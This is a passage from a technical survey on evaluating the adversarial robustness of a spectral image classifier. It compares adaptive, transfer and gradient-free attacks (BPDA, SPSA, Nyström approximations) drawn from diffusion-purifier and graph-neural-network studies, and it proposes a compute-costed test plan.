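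An earlier paper, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), attributes most of DiffPure's robustness to the cleaning rather than the randomness. Under attack, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. But an attack that leaves 88% accuracy has apparently done little damage, so the comparison may not hold under a stronger attack.

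The disagreement is partly about which system to measure. If an attacker can learn the seed, the fixed-noise figure applies. If the noise is unpredictable and the attacker gets one attempt, the figure for unknown noise is closer to the real risk, though an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw each time. Du and colleagues propose measuring a third target, the average prediction over many purifications, which they approximate with 50. Averaging removes most of the randomness from the result, but the result describes a deployed system only if that system also averages.

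The rule for counting successful attacks can alone change a random defence's measured accuracy by many points. If a tester counts an image as broken as soon as one random run mislabels it, some of the successes are luck. Du and colleagues re-ran a published attack that had reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure, judged each example by 50 purifications, and measured 61.6%. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's version for random defences overstated accuracy because it accepted an example after one wrong label and stopped searching for a more reliable one. Fixing this lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62.1% to 56.3%.

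The spectral classifier has no random noise. Once the signs of the classifier's eigenvectors are fixed, a direct attack and the final test use the same function, so the tester doesn't have to make any of these choices.

### The price of a direct attack

Li, Sun and colleagues' attack on the original DiffPure uses 200 steps, with 20 random runs per step and 100 passes through the diffusion network per run, for a total of 400,000 passes per image. Du and colleagues report that 100 PGD steps can take several days on the slower purifiers. Liu and colleagues needed about five hours on four older GPUs for a short attack on 1,024 CIFAR images. Their longest attack, on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, took about seven days on eight Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs.

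That is 56 GPU-days. By the earlier estimate, attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time on the spectral classifier would take 2.3 days on a single H100, a faster processor. Evaluations of diffusion purifiers have therefore used much more GPU time than this attack would have needed.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) excluded diffusion models from its study of compression defences because testing them at scale took too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier without randomness and tests it against an attacker who knows the seed, which avoids the dispute over noise. But the attack uses BPDA, which only approximates the gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, a DiffPure-type model kept 86% accuracy under BPDA and about 42% when the attack used the exact gradient.

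*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of denoising steps to 29 on ImageNet, which makes exact gradients easier to compute. It reports a record robust accuracy of 44.23% at 4/255 under AutoAttack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaging against diffusion purifiers, so this accuracy may also drop under a stronger attack.

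*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) is the most careful recent evaluation. It tests purifiers on web pages that an AI agent reads as images, using an attack that computes exact gradients through every denoising pass and averages over the noise. When the researchers continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages as a check, one purifier's accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points and another's by 15, so even an attack with exact gradients can overstate accuracy if it stops too soon. They also raised the budget to 128/255, which lets an attacker turn every page almost uniformly grey. The two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Some of that may be lucky guessing, but the attack may also still have been missing errors.

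### How often such defences fail

Uesato and colleagues chose four defences to re-test because the designs suggested that the original attacks would miss errors. All four fell to 10% accuracy or below. The adversarially trained network, which they did not suspect, held up. These five correct predictions are better evidence for judging a test by its design than for any general failure rate, because they picked the four defences they expected to fail. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that breaks a defence than one that fails.

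Some defences lose only part of their apparent robustness. Räber and colleagues attacked several compression methods on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. JPEG kept 5% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, but two learned methods that fill in realistic detail kept 35% and 39%. At 8/255, both kept about 21%. Most of these attacks used only ten PGD steps, so stronger attacks could lower the figures further. DiffPure still has more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after four years of stronger attacks, as long as the attacker does not know the random noise it adds.

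The record is also an imperfect guide to the spectral classifier. The preprocessing defences and purifiers mostly protect an ordinary network that PGD can fool on almost every image, so an attacker only has to get a change past the protective step. The spectral classifier contains no such network. Its transfer test had the same flaw as the denoiser's, because the surrogate lacked the part of the target that was supposed to provide robustness, but that flaw alone is not enough to predict how far the classifier's accuracy would fall under a direct attack.

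## Direct attacks on graph models that use eigenvectors

The closest published tests of a model like the spectral classifier come from research on graph neural networks, since none of the image defences above computes eigenvectors. Some of these networks filter a graph through its leading eigenvectors or take Laplacian eigenvectors as inputs. Direct attacks on these models usually did more damage than transferred ones, and they broke one defence that had seemed robust to transfer attacks. But on another eigenvector model, a transfer attack did more damage than the direct one.

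### Changing edges instead of pixels

A graph neural network classifies whole graphs or the nodes within them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation, and the network predicts each paper's subject from its own data and its links. A common type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), repeatedly mixes each node's data with that of its neighbours. In most of the studies below, the attacker adds or removes edges but does not alter the nodes' data. The perturbation budget limits how many edges the attacker can change, usually as a percentage of the edges in the graph.

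An edge is either present or absent, so PGD can't change it in small steps. Attackers instead use PGD to assign each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability of adding or removing the edge between them. They then draw several graphs from these probabilities and keep the most damaging one. An evasion attack changes edges after training, while a poisoning attack changes them before training, so the model learns from the altered graph.

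### Seven defences under two kinds of attack

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that hardly any had been tested against an attack designed for that defence. They chose seven, mostly highly cited, to cover the main types, and fixed the list before running any experiments. Their results are therefore a better guide to how often such defences fail than the 2018 re-tests by Uesato and colleagues, who chose image defences because the attacks originally used to test them looked weak.

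For the transfer test, they found harmful edge changes on an undefended GCN and applied them to each defence. For the adaptive test, they optimized the changes against the defended model. They also tuned the defences' settings to resist the adaptive attacks, so that no defence would fail merely because it was poorly configured.

They summarized robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because a user whose model does worse than that would be better off discarding the graph. The area was 40% smaller on average under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Transfer attacks therefore overstated robustness, though the 40% is a relative difference in area and not a difference of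 40 percentage points in accuracy.

The transfer test also made the defences look better than the undefended GCN, because only the GCN faced changes designed to fool it. The MNIST comparison by Garg and colleagues was unequal in the same way. When every model faced attacks designed for it, almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues think even this comparison may favour the defences, because many researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN.

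They then tried each model's adaptive attack on all the others. The attack designed for the target was the strongest in 15 of the 16 cases, which covered seven defences and the GCN, each under evasion and poisoning. These results are for attacks on the whole test set of Cora ML, a network of 2,485 papers on seven subjects, linked by 5,069 citations.

### SVD-GCN and its low-rank filter

SVD-GCN is the defence most like the spectral classifier. It replaces the graph's adjacency matrix A with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the parts of A belonging to its r largest singular values. When A is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so this amounts to keeping r eigenvectors. An ordinary GCN then processes the filtered matrix. The designers had noticed that Nettack, a well-known attack, mainly disturbed the parts with small singular values, which the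 filter removes.

The filter in this defence deletes most of the edges that Nettack adds, so Nettack wastes much of its budget. A gradient attack is also difficult, because the gradients through the singular vectors are unstable.

Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter, during the attack only, with an estimate of how much of each new edge would survive it. Think of each row of A as a point in space. Adding an edge between nodes i and j moves point i along axis j, and point j along axis i. The filter projects the points onto the space spanned by the r leading eigenvectors $v_k$, so the surviving share of a move along axis j is the jth diagonal entry of the projection matrix P. Averaging the shares for the two nodes gives a weight for the edge:

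$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^T \qquad\qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

$$\text{filter}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{filter}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

Here δA is the attacker's change, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The weights depend only on the clean graph, so the attacker computes them once, and the gradient with respect to δA is simple and stable. The method assumes that the leading eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found to be true in practice. They used the estimate only to choose the edges and measured accuracy on the real model with its filter intact.

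The weights also explain why transferred changes fail. The diagonal entries of P add up to r, which was 50 in these tests, so their average over 2,485 nodes is 0.02. An edge between two typical nodes therefore loses about 98% of its strength in the filter. But the leading eigenvectors have large entries at a few nodes, mostly those with many neighbours, and the adaptive attacks concentrated on edges between these few nodes, which keep almost all of their strength.

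The attacks broke the defence. In the poisoning test, changing 2.5% of the edges in Cora ML (about 127) reduced accuracy across the whole test set to 24%. In the evasion test, changing 5% (about 253) reduced it to 9%, which is worse than guessing at random among the seven subjects. Even the single-step gradient attack, which was weak against every other defence, worked well here.

SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack. They took Nettack's changes and replaced the leading singular values and vectors of those changes with ones from the clean graph, so that the filter would let more through. This produced fractional edges throughout the graph, which a real attacker could not create. Even with that advantage, the attack did much less damage, which shows that an attack designed with knowledge of the defence can still be too weak.

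The first working version of the successful attack took about three days to build, compared with half an hour for the attack on another of the seven defences, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. The extra time went into finding a usable substitute for the unstable gradient. This approximation made the attack stronger because the exact gradient was so unstable, whereas in the tests of DiffPure, attacks that used approximate gradients were weaker than those that used exact ones.

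### Stored graphs as a minimum test

Transferred changes still did serious damage to many defences, whether they had been made against one other defence or against two at once. The most effective changes often came from attacks on ProGNN, which adjusts the graph while it trains. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a minimum test. If any one of these graphs removes a new defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust, and nobody needs to spend days designing an attack to prove it.

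Passing the test proves little about a defence's robustness. The changes that break SVD-GCN are unlike those that break the other models, so if SVD-GCN had been invented after the collection was made, it would have passed part of the test until graphs made against it were added. A saved set of adversarial MNIST images from many classifiers would be equally useful, but it would likewise miss weaknesses in the spectral classifier.

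### Laplacian eigenvectors as inputs

A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node, whether or not an edge joins them, so it needs each node's position in the graph as an extra input. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) attacks five such models, two of which, SAN and GPS, use Laplacian eigenvectors to encode position. SAN finds the smallest eigenvalues of the scaled Laplacian and gives each node its entries in the matching eigenvectors. The trained SAN models used 10 to 24 eigenvectors, so a node receives much the same information as an image does in the spectral classifier, which uses 20.

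Foth and colleagues list the same three obstacles to a gradient that arise in the spectral classifier: arbitrary signs, repeated eigenvalues and close eigenvalues.

Foth and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the clean graph once and used them to estimate those of the altered graph. If the attacker changes the Laplacian by δL, the first-order estimate for each eigenvalue is $\lambda_k + v_k^T\,\delta L\,v_k$. They estimated the eigenvectors by applying the exact derivative, which divides by the differences between eigenvalues, to the attacker's whole change instead of a tiny one. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors in both formulas are those of the clean graph, which stay fixed during the attack, so the eigenvectors' signs can't flip between steps and no step needs a new decomposition. However, the estimates get worse as the attacker changes more edges, and close eigenvalues still produce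 very large terms.

Repeated eigenvalues need separate treatment, as a small example shows. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and a solver may return (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as its eigenvectors. If the lower-right entry rises to 1 + ε, the eigenvectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). They turn by 45 degrees however small ε is, and the first-order formula misses the jump because it leaves out terms with a zero denominator.

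The jump disappears if the attacker starts from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally valid eigenvectors of the original matrix. In general, suppose an eigenvalue occurs r times and the solver returns the columns of V as its eigenvectors. The attacker computes the small r × r matrix $V^T \delta L\, V$, finds its eigenvectors Q, and replaces V with VQ. The first-order formulas are then valid for the change $\delta L$.

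Foth and colleagues also tested an alternative that keeps the ordinary solver. This method shifts the eigenvalues just enough to put every pair at least 0.0001 apart, leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, and then backpropagates as usual. The two methods worked about equally well.

### When transfer and random changes did better

The most detailed results for SAN come from CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each. The nodes form six groups with one labelled node in each, and the model has to assign the other nodes to their groups. An edge can affect SAN's output through the eigenvectors and through the attention step, which treats joined and unjoined pairs of nodes differently. Foth and colleagues ran the attack with gradients through either route or both, changing 1% of the edges. In a harder version, the attacker could not change the edges of labelled nodes.

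| Gradient used by the attack on SAN | Accuracy, any edge | Accuracy, labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| None (random changes) | 65.7% | 68.9% |
| Eigenvectors only, first-order formulas | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| Eigenvectors only, backpropagation | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Attention only | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Both, first-order formulas | 54.0% | 63.3% |
| Both, backpropagation | 54.4% | 62.9% |

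On SAN, adding the eigenvector gradient to the attention gradient made almost no difference, so an attacker could skip it. The spectral classifier has no attention gradient, so the two eigenvector-only rows are the relevant ones for it. When the attacker could change any edge, those attacks beat random changes by 9 to 11 percentage points, so an eigenvector gradient can clearly guide an attack. When the labelled nodes were protected, the advantage was less than 2 points.

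On another dataset, Reddit Threads, edge changes transferred from a plain GCN did more damage to SAN than the direct attack designed for it. The dataset consists of small graphs, with about 24 nodes on average, in which edges join users who replied to each other. The model has to decide whether a thread is a discussion. Foth and colleagues suggest that the first-order estimate may have added noise to the gradient or made the search harder. The eigenvectors can't be the whole explanation, because GPS also uses them and the direct attack on GPS beat transfer on the same data.

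The two remaining datasets contain trees of users who shared a news story, and the model has to detect fake news. Here the attacker attached users from other trees. On the celebrity-news set, with a budget of 10%, random additions reduced SAN's accuracy from 98% to 87.5%, while the variants of the direct attack left it between 89.5% and 94%, so the direct attack showed no advantage. The test used only 50 graphs, so each graph accounts for 2 percentage points and the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance.

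For some models on the celebrity-news set, the strongest attack was the best of those transferred from the other transformers. Picking the best of up to eight attacks takes much more computation than running one, but a real attacker could do it. Transferred examples therefore belong in the final set of attacks even when the tester has a direct attack.

### Earlier shortcuts around the decomposition

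Attackers had used perturbation formulas to avoid recomputing eigenvalues before anyone applied them to transformers. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked methods that give each node a short list of numbers describing its place in the graph. Their main target, DeepWalk, learns these numbers from random walks. For the scaled Laplacian, they estimate the effect of changing a single edge between nodes i and j as

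$$\Delta\lambda_k \approx \pm\Big[\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2 - \lambda_k\big(u_k(i)^2 + u_k(j)^2\big)\Big], \qquad u_k(i) = \frac{v_k(i)}{\sqrt{D_i}}$$

with a plus sign for an added edge and a minus sign for a removed one. $D_i$ is the degree of node i. The estimate takes a few multiplications per eigenvalue, so an attacker can score thousands of possible edges from one decomposition.

For DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann compared a similar closed-form estimate with the true loss on 20,000 possible changes and found a correlation of 0.90. The estimate from a gradient-based version of their attack had a correlation of only 0.11. They had expected gradients to be of limited use, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an edge can only be added or removed entirely.

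They also tested whether an attack on DeepWalk transfers to Laplacian eigenvectors. They removed 6.3% of the edges from a citation network, chosen to damage DeepWalk, and its classification score fell by 5.2%. On the same altered graph, the score of a classifier based on Laplacian eigenvectors fell by 4.6%, compared with 0.5% when a simple rule chose which edges to remove. Transfer to eigenvector features can therefore work well, but DeepWalk was a favourable surrogate because it implicitly factorizes a matrix closely related to the Laplacian. A small neural network trained on pixels has no such relationship to the spectral classifier.

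Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, measured how much an attack weakens when it approximates eigenvalues to save computation. Their attack changes edges to move the Laplacian's eigenvalues as far as possible. The full version decomposes the Laplacian at every step. The faster version tracks only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues, recomputes them every ten steps, and estimates them with a first-order formula in between.

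| Evasion attack on a GCN, 5% of edges | Cora: time | Cora: error | Citeseer: time | Citeseer: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 18.4% | – | 29.5% |
| Full decomposition | 213 s | 22.0% | 116 s | 31.4% |
| First-order shortcut | 75 s | 21.2% | 61 s | 30.5% |

On Cora, the shortcut cut the running time by nearly two-thirds and lost about a fifth of the attack's effect. On Citeseer, it halved the time and lost about half of the effect. Ordinary PGD on the GCN's loss did better than either version, with an error of 23.7% on Cora and 34.9% on Citeseer. Large changes to the eigenvalues evidently do not necessarily change the predicted labels, so an attack on the spectral classifier should raise the classifier's loss rather than just change its spectrum.

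*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) needs only one query to the model, but the eigenvector it uses comes from the model's outputs, not the graph's Laplacian.

### What carries over to the image classifier

The failure of SVD-GCN suggests one way the spectral classifier could do well in a transfer test without being robust. Both models keep only a few leading eigenvectors, and the spectral classifier keeps 20 of 11,000. Changes crafted on a network without this filter may fall mostly in the part the classifier discards, but an attacker who knows which part it keeps can target that part.

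The first-order formulas also apply here, and they suit the MNIST test particularly well because every attack on a single image starts from the same clean graph. One five-second decomposition could therefore serve all 1,000 attacks. The tester would still have to check each finished image on the real classifier, which takes about 83 minutes on an H100, compared with 2.3 days for a full decomposition at every step. Moving one image changes only that image's edges and its neighbours' degrees, so the estimate may be more accurate here than on a graph of 117 nodes, but no one has tested this. If the estimate is poor, recomputing the eigenvectors every ten steps, as Lin and colleagues did, would take about 4,000 decompositions, or five and a half hours.

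Pushing eigenvalues apart is less suitable for a large graph. Keeping 11,000 eigenvalues at least 0.0001 apart takes up 1.1 of the range from 0 to 2, so separating them could shift many of them noticeably. A tester could instead separate only the 20 eigenvalues that the classifier uses from their neighbours.

The accuracy figures, including the drop to 9%, can't be used to estimate how far the spectral classifier would fall, because the two attackers can make different changes to the graph. An attacker on SVD-GCN can join any two nodes, including the best-connected ones. Against the spectral classifier, an attacker who alters one image changes all 10,999 of its edges together, can't set any of them independently, and can't change the edges between other images. The scaled Laplacian also divides by the degrees, which should reduce the influence of the well-connected nodes that the attacks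 on SVD-GCN exploited.

Edges in the weighted image graph vary smoothly, so the tester does not need the probabilities and random draws that graph attackers use. Each edge in the thresholded image graph is either present or absent, as in a citation network. A formula that scores whole edges could identify which ones are most useful to add or remove, but the tester would then have to find an image within the budget that produces those changes.

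Attacks that change the nodes' data seem closer to attacks that change pixels. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the best such change for a simplified GCN. It is the product of a graph factor, which sets the size of the change at each node and grows with the square root of the node's degree, and a direction, which depends only on the model's weights. On graphs with continuous node data, the attack transferred to four other types of graph network with 97% to 104% of its original efficiency. Mafi and colleagues attribute this near-perfect transfer to the graph factor, which is the same for every model that uses the same graph. In the spectral classifier, however, the data determine the graph, whereas in these models the graph stays fixed when a node's data change. A neural-network surrogate trained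 on MNIST pixels has no graph, so it does not share the graph factor with the spectral classifier.

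## Affordable direct tests and a complete test plan

A direct attack does not always need the exact gradient. A tester can estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs, search at random, or use the gradient of a simpler function that behaves almost the same. These methods need very different amounts of computation. On the spectral classifier, one needs a single eigenvector computation to craft examples for all 1,000 images, while another needs 25,600 computations for each image.

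### Estimating the gradient from outputs

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is an optimization method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It lowers the target's lead F(x), the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Each step of the attack on an MNIST image has four parts:

1. Draw n random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each a list of 784 entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
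2. For each direction, compute the lead at $x + c\,v_i$ and at $x - c\,v_i$, where c is a small number such as 0.01.
3. Average the results into an estimated gradient:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F(x + c\,v_i) - F(x - c\,v_i)}{2c}\;v_i$$

4. Move the image a short way against G, then project it back to the allowed set.

When c is small, the fraction is approximately the sum of all 784 derivatives, each with a random sign. Multiplying by one pixel's entry in $v_i$ restores the correct sign of that pixel's own derivative and leaves the signs of the others random, so the others tend to cancel in the average. With D pixels, the cosine between G and the true gradient is typically about

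$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (D-1)/n}}$$

For MNIST, this formula gives a cosine of 0.37 with 128 directions and 0.96 with 8,192. An attack can still work with a low cosine because the errors partly cancel over many steps. Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended ImageNet network to 0% accuracy with 8,192 directions per step, even though the formula gives a cosine of only 0.23 for that network's input of about 150,000 numbers.

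Each direction takes two evaluations, so 100 steps with 128 directions take 25,600 evaluations per image. On the spectral classifier, every evaluation requires solving a new eigenproblem. At five seconds each on an H100, one image takes 36 hours and 100 images take 148 days. An evaluation needs only the 20 eigenvectors and no gradient, so the Lanczos method might finish it in under 0.1 seconds, which would reduce the 148 days to three. The settings that Uesato and colleagues used, up to 100 steps with 8,192 directions, would take 1.6 million evaluations per image. They tested the slow PixelDefend defence on only 100 images because testing more would have taken too much computation.

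Only images that resist the attack need the full number of steps. Uesato and colleagues stopped the attack once the lead fell below −5, which in many cases took fewer than ten steps.

Attacking 100 images in one graph saves much more. Each evaluation probes all 100 images, each in its own random direction, and gives 100 separate leads. Changes to the other 99 images also affect each image's lead, but they are independent of that image's direction, so they add noise without biasing the estimate. Attacking all 100 images together takes 25,600 eigenproblems, or 36 hours at five seconds each. Finally, the tester puts each altered image alone into a clean graph to check whether it still fools the classifier.

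With the weighted model, the tester can also choose better directions. The model's gradient is a combination of the differences between the attacked image and the other images, and the nearest neighbours dominate it. If 50 neighbours account for nearly all of the gradient, the tester can draw directions from the 50-dimensional space spanned by those neighbours' differences from the attacked image. With 128 directions, the cosine would rise from 0.37 to about 0.85.

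SPSA also works on the thresholded model, even though that model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, because SPSA measures the effect of finite changes to the input. A random change of 0.01 per pixel typically alters the distance to another image by about 0.01. If a fifth of an image's distances lie between 8.5 and 9.5, about 44 of them are within 0.01 of the threshold, so most probes will add or remove edges and change the scores.

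### Random search and label-only attacks

Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. Its ℓ∞ version picks a random square of pixels, changes them by the full budget and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the other classes falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The ℓ2 version moves part of the budget from one square to another. Each proposed change takes one evaluation of the classifier.

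*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists Square Attack as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. It is the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, which makes it a useful check for gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, reports that Square Attack and FAB, AutoAttack's boundary-seeking attack, found nothing on its adversarially trained networks that Auto-PGD had missed.

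The spectral classifier compares images pixel by pixel and has no filters that respond to patches, so squares are an arbitrary shape to use against it. A tester could keep the same accept-or-reject rule but propose small moves towards randomly chosen nearby images of other digits. Testing one image with 5,000 proposals would take seven hours with full decompositions or about eight minutes with Lanczos.

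Some attacks need only the target's final label. The Boundary Attack (2017) starts from an image that the target already assigns to another class and moves it step by step towards the original image, rejecting any step that makes the label correct. According to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries. The guidelines recommend at least one label-only attack, because a defence that rounds or thresholds its scores can defeat SPSA and similar methods.

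The spectral classifier's scores are available, so a label-only attack adds less here, but its starting point is still worth computing. The tester draws a straight line from the test image to the nearest training image of another digit and halves the interval ten times. This takes ten evaluations and locates a change of label to within a thousandth of the line's length. Few of these points will lie within an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but other attacks can start from them.

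### Starting from transferred examples

A transferred example that fails to change the label may still have reduced that label's lead over the others. Starting SPSA from that image instead of the original requires no extra computation, since the transfer test has already produced it.

The surrogates can also supply search directions. Suppose a tester has Q surrogates and computes each one's gradient at the current image. From these, the tester builds Q perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_Q$ of length 1 and measures how the target's lead changes along each:

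$$G = \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{F(x + c\,u_q) - F(x - c\,u_q)}{2c}\;u_q$$

The result is the part of the target's gradient that lies in the space spanned by the surrogates' gradients. In the earlier example with linear models, the surrogate's weights were (1, 1, 1, 1) and the target's were (1, 1, 1, −0.5). A transfer attack from a second surrogate alone, with weights (0, 0, 0, 1), would raise the target's score. But the target's weights equal the first surrogate's minus 1.5 times the second's, so with both surrogates, four evaluations recover the target's weights exactly, which makes the attack as strong as a direct one.

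With five surrogates, each step takes ten evaluations and a 40-step attack takes 400 per image, compared with 25,600 for SPSA. The attack cannot find a weakness outside the surrogates' span, so each step should also include a few random directions. Carlini and colleagues note that prior knowledge like that from the surrogates also strengthens NES, a close relative of SPSA.

### A smooth replacement for the backward pass

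Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to run PGD on a model with one component that has no usable gradient. Write q for that component and g for a smooth function with similar outputs. The attacker runs the real model forwards, including q, to get the loss. On the way back, the attacker uses the derivative of g in place of the derivative of q:

$$\nabla_x \ell \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\,\nabla_q \ell$$

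The last factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's output, computed at the real value q(x). If q cleans an image only slightly, g can return its input unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA and used it, with two other methods, on defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on unusable gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy against BPDA, compared with 10% against SPSA in tests by Uesato and colleagues.

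The replacement, g, should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, which amounts to a transfer attack from a smoothed copy, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on another defence was many times less effective. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared BPDA with transfer on networks that round their internal values, an operation whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Without rounding, PGD left 48.8% accuracy. With rounding after the first layer, BPDA left 48.7%, while transfer from the unrounded network left 51.0%, which on its own would have suggested that rounding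 gained two points. With rounding after the last block, transfer was the stronger attack, leaving 48.8% compared with 49.6% for BPDA.

BPDA can also fail badly if g approximates q poorly, as the tests of DiffPure showed. For the spectral classifier, the hard component is the eigenvector computation, which has a much better replacement than a function that returns its input.

### The Nyström extension

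The Nyström extension estimates a new point's entry in an eigenvector without recomputing the eigenvector. Each entry is a weighted sum of the other images' entries, so the tester can keep those entries fixed at their clean values and recompute only the weights. For an altered version x of test image i, the estimated feature is

$$\hat v_k(x) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_k}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{a(x, x_j)}{\sqrt{D(x)\,D_j}}\;v_k(j), \qquad D(x) = \sum_{j\ne i} a(x, x_j)$$

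where $a(x, x_j) = \exp(-0.1\,\|x - x_j\|^2)$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, the entries $v_k(j)$ and the degrees $D_j$ all come from one decomposition of the clean graph. If x is the unaltered image, the formula gives its feature exactly.

Nearly all the computation goes into finding the distances to the other 10,999 images, which takes 10,999 × 784, or about 8.6 million, multiplications. Computing the gradient takes about as many again. Forty PGD steps on 1,000 images therefore take about 690 billion multiplications, roughly 50 times as many as the same attack on the 200-unit network. A GPU can do this in seconds.

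Putting the formula into the linear classifier shows what the attack optimizes. Write $w_{ck}$ for the weight that digit c gives to feature k, and $b_c$ for the digit's constant. The score of digit c becomes

$$\hat s_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D(x)}}\sum_{j\ne i} a(x, x_j)\,h_c(j), \qquad h_c(j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_j}}\sum_{k=2}^{21}\frac{w_{ck}\,v_k(j)}{1-\lambda_k}$$

This is a kernel classifier. Each image j has a fixed weight $h_c(j)$ in the score of digit c, and its influence shrinks with distance from the input. The gradient points towards nearby images that favour a wrong digit and away from those that favour the right one. A neural-network surrogate may miss these directions.

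The gradient is also stable, because the Nyström formula never divides by the difference between two eigenvalues. The first-order formulas that Foth and colleagues used on graph transformers do divide by it, and they treat the change in the graph as small. The Nyström formula computes the new edge weights exactly, however far the image moves, but it ignores how the altered image affects the other images' features. This error is likely to be largest when the attacked image's closest neighbour has no other close neighbours, since that neighbour's features then depend strongly on the attacked image. Close eigenvalues also cause errors, because changing one image can then rotate whole eigenvectors.

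Before relying on the formula, a tester can compare its predicted leads with the true ones on 200 altered images, which takes 17 minutes with full decompositions. As in a transfer test, the tester then has to check every example on the true classifier, which requires solving one eigenproblem per example.

When too many examples fail this check, the tester can switch to BPDA, which computes the true eigenvectors at every step and uses the Nyström formula only for the gradient. This requires solving as many eigenproblems as an exact attack, but it avoids the adjoint method's linear systems and the unstable division.

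For the thresholded model, the forward pass should keep the hard threshold, with a smooth curve replacing it only on the backward pass. One choice is

$$a(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-9)/0.1}}$$

which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between distances of 8.5 and 9.5. A wider curve takes more edges into account but matches the real threshold less closely, so it makes sense to start wide and narrow it during the attack.

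The Nyström formula also reduces the compute needed to test random noise. The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 noise samples per image. With the formula, a GPU can score that many for all 1,000 images in minutes, leaving only the worst sample for each image to run through the true classifier.

### Why no standard benchmark covers this model

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to its PyPI page, it accepts only models whose gradients are generally nonzero, whose output doesn't depend on randomness, and which don't run an optimization loop to produce that output. Models that break these rules, according to the same page, often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

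The thresholded spectral classifier fails the first condition. Both versions probably fail the third, since each eigenvector is the solution to a minimization problem, which the solver finds iteratively. A good AutoAttack score for either version would therefore be weak evidence of robustness.

For such models, RobustBench's maintainers point to adaptive attacks, which they describe as very useful but time-consuming and, by definition, impossible to standardize. They accept adaptive results from outside researchers and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Someone testing the spectral classifier has to assemble their own attacks.

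### A proposed plan for the MNIST classifier

Nobody has run the plan below, and its compute requirements are estimates. The times assume that each full decomposition takes five seconds on one H100. The plan tests the weighted model at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The tester first decomposes the clean graph, fixes the signs of the eigenvectors and removes any test images that the classifier already mislabels. The final check puts one altered image at a time into an otherwise clean graph.

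| Test | Eigenproblems | Time | What a success shows | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise: one ordinary sample and the worst of 10,000 for each image | 2,000 | 3 hours | The image is fragile even without a skilled attacker | After both samples |
| Transfer from five surrogates | 5,000 | 7 hours | An attacker who has never seen the classifier can fool it | When another surrogate adds fewer than five new errors |
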